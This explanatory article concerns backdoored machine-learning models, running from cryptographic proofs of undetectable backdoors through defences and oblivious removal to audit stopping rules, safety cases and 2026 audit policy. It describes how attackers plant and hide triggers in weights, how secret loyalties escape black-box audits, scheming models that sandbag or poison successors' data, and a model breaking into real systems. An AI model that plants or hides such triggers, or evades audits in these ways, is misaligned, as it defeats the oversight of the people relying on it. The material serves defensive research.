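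This part of the result needs no cryptographic assumption. One is needed only for the claim that nobody without z can efficiently find two inputs that collide as closely. The trainer's advantage over everyone else grows roughly as 2^(n/m). In an experiment with n = 100 and m = 10, the secret z gave a product Az of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods run without z reached a length of 0.03.

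In that experiment, the researchers made Az so small that the statistical guarantee no longer applies, although they think the difference may still be undetectable in practice. They also built a working network that reduces pictures of clothing from 784 pixels to 256 numbers. For this network, √(m/n) is 0.57, so the bound guarantees little, and they leave the exact distance for later work.

Bogdanov and colleagues report that people without the key to the 2022 random-features backdoor can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. An undetectable backdoor therefore doesn't necessarily let its owner do anything that others can't.

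This result makes it hard to support the strongest claim an auditor might sign, that nothing remains in the weights from which the behavior could return. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain colliding inputs, though nobody can find them efficiently. The clean reference model therefore has almost the same weaknesses as the backdoored one, and the main difference is that someone knows where one of the backdoored model's weaknesses is. Auditors couldn't tell whether anyone has that knowledge by studying the weights, but they could replace the first layer with random numbers that the trainer didn't choose and then retrain the rest.

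### From theorems to working code

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor for ordinary trained image classifiers, including a vision transformer. These are more typical of what people download than models with random features or a frozen first layer. The attacker shifts some of the weights in the final layers along a secret direction that has only a few nonzero entries, so that a small change in the picture pushes the classifier toward the category the attacker wants. The attacker then adds random noise to the altered weights to hide the shift.

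Detecting this backdoor is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting slightly greater variation in otherwise random data along one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. On CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Across all the datasets tested, three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing. Fine-tuning sometimes weakened the backdoor, but not reliably.

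The proof compares the backdoored classifier with a copy of the original that has noise but no backdoor. It doesn't cover an auditor who has the original weights and can subtract them. An auditor without them might notice the noise, but rejecting models for it would also rule out harmless ones with the same noise. An auditor who knew the original's accuracy might also notice a drop of eight points.

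Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the 2022 construction using only two standard numerical libraries for Python, which shows that planting such a backdoor takes no special cryptographic software. They ran a few statistical tests comparing the weights and answers of backdoored and clean models and found no detectable difference, but this can't show that all efficient tests would fail. They didn't try to reproduce the part of the proof that connects the backdoor to lattice problems, and most of their results use a sampling method that only approximates the distribution in the theorem.

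### A game with a randomly chosen trigger

In all these constructions, the auditor examines a model without knowing any triggered input. A monitor that checks requests as they arrive has an easier task, because when someone uses the trigger, the monitor sees it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

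1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a known class.
2. A trigger x\* comes up at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x\*, but may differ from f on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, and has to say which.

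The defender sees the whole function, including its weights if it is a network. The trigger must be chosen at random because, if the attacker could choose x\*, either function could equally well be the original, and the defender could only guess.

One defense is to relearn the function from its own outputs. To check a suspicious input, the defender records the suspect function's outputs on a small random sample of inputs and learns a new function from them. A small sample probably contains none of the inputs whose outputs were altered, so the new function should give the unaltered output on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the new functions give a different output from the suspect function.

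How well this works depends on the VC dimension d of the class, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of yes and no answers. Up to a constant factor in the last term, the best confidence the defender can reach is

max(½, 1 − dε)

The proof uses samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs. With d = 100 and ε equal to one in a million, each sample can contain 200,000 inputs, and the defender is right more than 99.8% of the time. With ε equal to one in a thousand, each sample has only 200 inputs, and the proof guarantees nothing better than guessing. Because this defender always sees the suspicious input, rarer triggers are easier to catch here, whereas they are harder to catch in random testing.

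This defense wouldn't protect the coding model. If one request in 200 mentions Merrow Shipping, the samples could contain only about 40 requests, which is too few to train a model to write code.

The general learning method in the proof also takes an impractically long time. When Christiano and colleagues limit the defender to efficient methods, the outcome depends on the class of functions. Any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. However, the class of all circuits of reasonable size cannot be defended efficiently if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. This kind of obfuscation rewrites programs so that, if two programs have the same size and behavior, no efficient method can tell their rewritten versions apart. The attacker can use it to hide a special rule for x\*, and the defender then does no better than guessing, even when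 given x\*.

For decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, defense can be much quicker than learning. The defender only has to count the questions on the input's path through the tree. Suppose the honest and backdoored trees each have at most 1,000 endpoints, all inputs are equally likely, and the backdoor changes no more than one input in a trillion. If the trees give different answers on x\*, which reaches an endpoint after a questions in one tree and b in the other, they also differ on every input that follows the same two paths. These inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of the total, so a + b must be at least 40, and at least one of the paths must have 20 or more questions. A random input follows such a long path in the honest tree less than 0.1% of the time, since 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰ is about 0.001, so a long path is a good reason to reject the input.

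Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it examines how the function computes its output. They have few other examples, and one of their counterexamples shows that looking for unusual activity at each step of a logical formula can miss a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for certain kinds of task, backdoors can be removed without first being detected. The paper compares this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs. The dummy-backdoor method also removes backdoors whose triggers nobody knows, but only experiments support it.

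Their introductory example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo 1,000, which means keeping only the last three digits. P answers 15% of questions wrong, and these are scattered at random. Suppose 470 + 850 is one of them. The right answer is 320, but a user who asks P directly will get something else every time.

A second program, C, never puts the question to P in that form. It picks a random number u and calculates

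C(x, +, y) = P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u))

If u is 613, C queries P for 470 + 613 and gets 83, then for 850 − 613 and gets 237, and finally for 83 + 237 and gets 320. The random number cancels out. Each of the three queries has about an 85% chance of being one that P answers correctly, so the chance that all three answers are right is about 0.85³, or 61%.

A 61% success rate is worse than P's average, but C can repeat the calculation with new random numbers and take the most common answer. The chance that the right answer lacks a majority is about 1% after 101 repetitions and less than one in a million after 501. C therefore corrects P's answer to 470 + 850 without anyone discovering that P gets it wrong.

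The example works only if the errors are scattered. An attacker who corrupted the answer to every question beginning with 470 would defeat this version, because C always asks one of them. The constructions for machine learning guard against this by making each question, taken by itself, a random draw from ordinary inputs. An attacker then can't corrupt the answers to many of them without lowering the model's average accuracy.

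Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for three kinds of task:

- The right answer is close to a linear function of the input. To answer for an input x\*, the defender draws two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x\*, asks the model about those, and extends the line through the two answers to x\*. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of a few corrupted answers.
- The right answer is close to a polynomial of degree d. The method is the same, but it needs d + 1 points on the line and fits a curve through them.
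- The right answer is close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, one made up of a limited number of patterns that each have a substantial effect. This includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. The defender queries the model to find which patterns matter, then measures their sizes on trusted examples and builds a new model from them. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of patterns, so the attacker has almost no influence on the new one.

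The guarantees require only good average accuracy from the suspect model, which the defender can check on a modest number of random examples. The task must have one of these forms, and ordinary inputs must be spread evenly over a known range. The linear method also magnifies small errors. With 100 input numbers, the model's answers must usually be 2,000 times as precise as the result the basic version guarantees.

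An earlier way to neutralize a backdoor without detecting it is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. The 2022 paper proves that this works if the noise is larger than the attacker's alteration. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare a larger alteration, or corrupt the model's answers for every input near the target. Drawing questions from the whole range of inputs avoids that problem.

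No such method can work for every task. If a task's answers have no pattern, the model's answers to other questions provide no information about the one that matters. Goldwasser and colleagues show that in that case, cleaning a model is no easier than training a new one from random examples.

Nobody knows how to split a request for a login page into random requests whose answers combine into the right code. The software company could still use part of the idea by replacing every client name and date in a prompt with a random substitute before it reaches the model, then restoring the originals in the code. This would keep 2027 and Merrow Shipping from reaching the model even if nobody suspected they were triggers. No theorem covers this method, and it would not stop a trigger in the writing style or structure of a request.

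### How far the proofs reach

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the negative results together show that no efficient detector can reliably determine whether any given model from a capable adversary has a backdoor. A buyer who doesn't trust the trainer therefore can't rule out a backdoor by having auditors examine the finished model alone, however skilled they are. Better tools may still catch most of the backdoors attackers plant in practice, since few attackers so far have used cryptography.

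Much less has been proved about today's large language models. Choudhary and colleagues cite work by Kalavasis and colleagues that extends undetectable backdoors to language models. The method relies on obfuscation, which is still far too slow to use. Bogdanov and colleagues add that this construction requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary language models don't have. No one has yet proved whether a backdoor can be hidden this well in an ordinary language model.

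Christiano and colleagues are interested in sleeper behaviors that nobody planted, which pose a different problem from planted backdoors. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits, although it can produce networks that are hard to understand. Their positive results don't easily apply to accidental behaviors either, because no one chooses the trigger at random. Learning the function again may also reproduce the behavior, since a similar learning process created it.

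Auditors have an advantage if they can see how a model was made, but most of these theorems assume they can't. In the obfuscation example, the defender could easily find the trigger with one secret number from the construction. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a trainer could prove to the client that it ran the agreed program correctly, with random numbers that the client supplied or that several parties generated together. Such proofs currently take far more computation than the training. They also don't help when the client relies on the trainer to choose the data or design the method.

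The software company did its own fine-tuning, so these theorems don't rule out its auditors finding the training examples that mention Merrow Shipping.

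## Rules for declaring a removal complete

Even if the coding model's auditors read every training file and wrote prompts for every client, there would still be triggers they hadn't tried, so at some point they have to stop. A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, for ending the search and making an explicit claim. Auditors who choose the condition afterwards can stop at whichever result looks best, and a company waiting to use its model will encourage them to.

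The table compares seven rules. The last column shows how each would deal with the Merrow Shipping trigger, which the auditors don't know about.

| Auditors stop when | Strongest claim they can make | What they need | The client trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The known trigger fails in a retest | This trigger no longer works | Chat access and a few hours | Missed |
| A set number of audit rounds come out clean | A search of stated quality finds nothing | At least chat access, with the full cost again for every round | Caught only if some prompts name clients |
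| Independent teams find no new mechanisms | The same, with a rough estimate of how many they missed | Several teams with different tools and records | Caught if one team has the training files or usage logs |
| A search finds a set share of seeded controls and nothing else | The same, with a measured detection rate | Copies of the model and dozens of training runs | Probably caught if the controls include client names |
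| The model relearns the behavior no faster than a clean reference model | Nothing specific to the known trigger is left in the weights | The weights, the trigger and a clean reference model | Missed |
| The company has rebuilt the model from before the fault | Nothing that arose after that point is left in the weights | An old version of the model, trustworthy data and a new training run | Removed without anyone finding it, if the data are clean |
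| Never, because the company restricts the model's use instead | Nothing about the model, only that its faults can do little harm | Control over every copy for as long as it runs | Blocked if a code scanner recognizes the flaw |

### The coding model under each rule

Auditors should always retest the known trigger because doing so takes little effort, and a model that fails needs more work regardless of its other results. But a pass is very weak evidence that other triggers have been removed, as the coding model shows.

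Requiring several clean rounds helps only if the rounds differ. The auditors could have repeated their ordinary requests a hundred times without exposing the client trigger, but a single round drawn from the company's logs would probably have exposed it. Even independent rounds can miss a remaining mechanism. If each round has a 31% chance of detecting it, the AuditBench rate that best suits the coding model, a model that still has the mechanism passes three rounds about a third of the time (0.69³ ≈ 0.33).

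Rounds that rely on the same kind of access can also fail for the same reason, so three clean rounds of chat may provide little more evidence than one. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models with a secret loyalty to one party, which escaped audits that could only prompt the model and read its answers. It also cites an earlier auditing game in which direct questioning never revealed the hidden objective under realistic access, although tools that read the model's activations could reveal it.

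Agreement between independent teams can also be misleading. Suppose two teams search the unrepaired coding model, and each reports only the 2027 trigger. Capture-recapture then gives an estimated total of 1 × 1 / 1 = 1, which suggests that no triggers are missing. But both teams may have varied the dates in their prompts and left out the names. The rule works better if the company gives the teams different material. One team could search the training files for database commands that contain a visitor's input, which would turn up the flawed examples for both the year and the client. Another could run the same search on several months of the model's output.

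A rule based on seeded controls has to specify which kinds of control the search must find. Suppose the rule requires the search to find 75% of 30 planted triggers. The search finds all ten nonsense phrases, nine of the ten dates and four of the ten client names, which is 77% overall. The auditors could stop searching, even though the search misses most client names. If the 75% threshold applied to each kind separately, the search would fail, and the auditors would have to improve it for client names, which would probably lead them to Merrow Shipping.

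This rule requires a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that a search finds at least 95% of comparable triggers, auditors would have to plant 59 and find them all. They can save training runs by planting several triggers in one copy of the model, but removing or even finding one may then affect the others. Different people should plant the triggers and search for them, because anyone who did both would look for the kinds they had planted.

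Auditors can make a stronger claim about the 2027 trigger from a relearning test than from any retest. But they can run the test only on triggers they know about, so an unknown trigger could still cause the model to give the Merrow Shipping team flawed code the same afternoon.

Rebuilding the coding model from older files could remove both triggers, but the auditors would have to know when the fault began. They might date it from the oldest file with flawed code for 2027 and miss Merrow Shipping examples that had entered the files a year earlier. Going further back is safer but discards more of the company's work.

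The general model may not be clean either. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* cites a study by Souly and colleagues in which around 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during the original training of models with up to 13 billion parameters. A company that downloads a model usually can't see its training data, and couldn't check it for a few hundred documents even if it could.

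Instead of clearing the model, the company can restrict its use. It might keep the model away from client work, have a programmer review everything it writes, or scan its code for the database flaw. If the scanner blocked flawed code for Merrow Shipping, the company could also identify the trigger from the blocked requests. But a different flaw could get past the scanner, and staff may bypass a review that slows them down. Unlike an audit, the restrictions also have to continue for as long as the company uses the model.

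### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Seeded controls may not resemble the faults that arise in practice. Detection rates in AuditBench varied widely with how the researchers had planted the behavior, and the recklessness that Anthropic found in Mythos 5 had no trigger word. An auditor who had tested a search only on planted trigger words would not have known how well it detected that kind of fault.

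Seeded controls are still good at exposing a weak search. If auditors miss half of the triggers their colleagues planted, nobody should rely on their failure to find others, unless the planted ones were unusually hard to find. Planting several kinds of trigger and reporting the worst result also makes it less likely that success with an easy kind will hide failures with harder ones.

Auditors can answer more of the objection by using real faults, which they didn't plant, as controls. The coding model's auditors already have one in the 2027 trigger. They could give the unrepaired model to five new teams, without mentioning 2027, and count how many find the trigger. If only one team does, the search is too weak to support any declaration. If all five do, that is encouraging, but a customer's complaint revealed this fault, and faults discovered first tend to be easier to find.

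Nobody knows how closely planted faults resemble natural ones, so auditors can't use a high detection rate for planted faults to estimate how many natural faults remain. A low rate is still a sound reason to keep searching.

### How a safety case would argue that the behavior is gone

Whichever rule auditors use, someone has to explain why the result is good enough for the model's intended use. A safety case does this with a structured argument supported by evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety cases come from safety-critical industries and that the argument has to be defensible. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are "safe enough", meaning that they don't pose unacceptable risk.

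In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that engineers start by drawing a boundary around the system to separate the parts they are responsible for from its surroundings. They then specify the conditions in which people will use it, called the operational design domain. The software company could put both the coding model and the code scanner inside the boundary, and limit the domain to writing clients' websites on the company's own servers. The argument would no longer hold if the company switched off the scanner or published the weights.

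Within those limits, the company might claim that it can use the model without an unacceptable risk of delivering code with the database flaw. It could support this with four further claims:

1. The year 2027 no longer triggers the flaw. The evidence is a retest in contexts that the corrective training left out, with a clean reference model for comparison.
2. A search that finds most triggers of each relevant kind found no others. The evidence is the detection rate for each kind, along with a search of the training files and logs.
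3. If a trigger remains, the flawed code won't reach a client. The evidence is a test of the scanner on many versions of the flaw.
4. The first three claims will stay true. The company promises to repeat the tests after any further fine-tuning.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts such evidence into families. A retest is empirical evidence, a relearning test is comparative, an experiment that disables the responsible neurons is mechanistic, and records from real use form another family. The distinction is useful because evidence from different families is less likely to fail for the same reason.

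Setting out the argument also exposes its assumptions. The auditors assumed that only 2027 caused the flaw. That assumption becomes the second claim, so a reviewer can ask for the detection rate on client names. If nobody has measured that rate, the company has to measure it or make a weaker claim.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for a harder problem. It defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend, so a scheming model has a hidden objective and works to protect it. The paper expresses the risk as the product of three probabilities: that the model can scheme, that it will if it can, and that its scheming will cause an unacceptable outcome at some point in its lifecycle. A developer can argue that any of the three is low.

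Balesni and colleagues argue that a developer could show that the model lacks the ability to scheme, that it couldn't cause serious harm even if nobody tried to stop it, or that safeguards would hold even if it tried to defeat them. They treat evidence that the model has good goals only as support, because they consider the science behind it too immature to rely on alone. In 2024, they already thought that leading models were on the verge of being able to scheme. Since then, Mythos 5 has broken into real systems during tests, so the first two arguments are now hard to make for the strongest models, which leaves the argument from safeguards.

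The same breakdown works for a repaired model:

risk = P(a mechanism remains) × P(something activates it, if it remains) × P(harm results, if something activates it)

One clean audit left a 23% chance that the coding model has a remaining mechanism. Suppose ordinary work is certain to activate it, and the scanner misses 5% of flawed code, independently each time. The formula covers the model's whole period of use, so its last probability is the chance that any flawed code gets through in that time. If the model writes 100 pieces of flawed code and the company only blocks the ones the scanner detects, that chance is 99%, and the risk is about 23%. Using 5% as the last probability would understate the risk as about 1.2%.

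The company can justify the lower figure if it stops the model at the scanner's first alarm and investigates. Flawed code then reaches a client only if the scanner misses the first flawed piece, and the chance of that is 5%. A safeguard therefore reduces the risk much more if the company treats an alarm as a sign that the removal failed. These numbers are illustrations, and Balesni and colleagues warn that numerical estimates made with current methods would very likely be inaccurate.

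Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticizes a proposal that companies halt development whenever outside auditors find a safety case unconvincing. Westover doubts that safety cases will stop dangerous models from being used, and argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. In Westover's view, auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under great pressure to approve, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval.

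The objection is strong for a capable model that may have a hidden objective, because the evidence comes mostly from tests the model may recognize. It is weaker for the coding model, because the company knows exactly what the flaw looks like and can check every line of code for it. Westover's point about pressure applies to both. If auditors can negotiate the required detection rate after seeing the result, the safety case will probably pass.

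### When someone may have planted the fault

The amount of evidence auditors need also depends on where the fault came from. Long explains that safety assurance usually concerns harm from a system's intended use and leaves out adversarial use. That approach suits accidental faults. If old templates for 2027 projects happened to contain bad code, nobody designed that code to escape an audit, so auditors will probably find other faults from the same source by sampling enough of the model's ordinary work.

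A saboteur can choose triggers that never appear in ordinary work, and can plant an obvious one to distract auditors from another. Finding one deliberate trigger should therefore make auditors think it more likely that others exist. In XZ Utils, for example, reviewers soon found a second piece of sabotage.

Auditors can need many more clean audits when they suspect sabotage than when they suspect an accidental fault. Suppose they start with a 10% chance that an accidental fault has a second mechanism, and each audit would detect that mechanism 58% of the time. One clean audit brings the chance below 5%. For suspected sabotage, they might start at 60% and expect each audit to detect a well-hidden trigger only 31% of the time. One clean audit then leaves a 51% chance, and getting below 5% takes ten independent clean audits.

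Even ten may be too few. A saboteur who can try the auditors' tools in advance will keep only the triggers that escape them, so the real detection rate may be close to zero. The cryptographic constructions show that, for some kinds of model, a capable enough saboteur could defeat every efficient search. Auditors who suspect sabotage should therefore rely less on searching the finished model and more on rebuilding it from sources the suspect couldn't alter. If that isn't possible, the company has to restrict the model's use.

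The company's records may show whether the bad code was careless or deliberate. Bad code from many contributors over several years looks like carelessness. If all the Merrow Shipping examples came from one account and broke only the code that protects the client's customer data, someone probably wanted that data. Often the records won't be enough to tell, and the company then has to compare the costs of being wrong. If a rebuild costs $50,000 and a stolen database would cost $5 million, rebuilding is worthwhile once it lowers the chance of a theft by more than one percentage point.

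A hidden objective can call for the higher burden of proof even if nobody planted it, because a scheming model may act like a saboteur. Balesni and colleagues list ways it could do so, including deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities and poisoning its successor's training data. The risk of poisoning is another reason to keep the coding model's own output out of the data for a rebuild.

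### What developers and governments require so far

In September 2026, six large AI companies signed an accord with the White House that includes independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as part of a self-regulatory framework. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates the companies have since agreed to. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

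These terms set no standard for declaring a fault removed. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as saying the controls should keep models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." This requirement fits the incidents of summer 2026, when models broke into real systems. The coding model would comply with it fully, because it only writes code that lets other people into systems and never enters one it shouldn't.

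An Illinois law signed in July 2026 goes further than a voluntary pledge by requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A yearly audit of a developer differs from an investigation of one repaired model, which may need a decision within days and another after the next update. The software company isn't a frontier developer, so the law wouldn't require anyone to audit the coding model.

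In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its early guidelines, which it expects to change, cover technical safeguards, investigations of misalignment incidents, and operations. OpenAI is still working on a framework to codify them.

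In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the process from training to release. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. The reviews cover the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short. During research, the company doesn't yet rely on a model's alignment alone to prevent harm. Balesni and colleagues also give alignment a secondary role.

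Before OpenAI lets employees use a model outside its closed environment, it replays records of earlier work with its coding assistant and measures how the model behaves. The coding model should have had a similar test using the software company's records, which would have included requests from the Merrow Shipping team. But such a review leads to a decision about release, which can be reasonable even if a fault remains, as long as the safeguards are good enough. A company that approves a model on these grounds shouldn't tell its users that the fault is gone.

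Outside auditors also need the independence to report that a removal failed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organizations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols address disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The publication rules matter most for a stopping rule, because outsiders can't judge a clean result without knowing how many failed audits came before it.

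Formal standards are still some way off. The UK's AI Security Institute, which investigated the Mythos 5 attacks, plans to help developers establish good practice that could later inform such standards, but it isn't seeking to impose requirements (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). For now, the auditors the six companies hire by December 31 will largely have to choose their own rules. They could publish each rule before the audit begins, including the claim they hope to make, the kinds of trigger they will plant and the share of each kind they must find.
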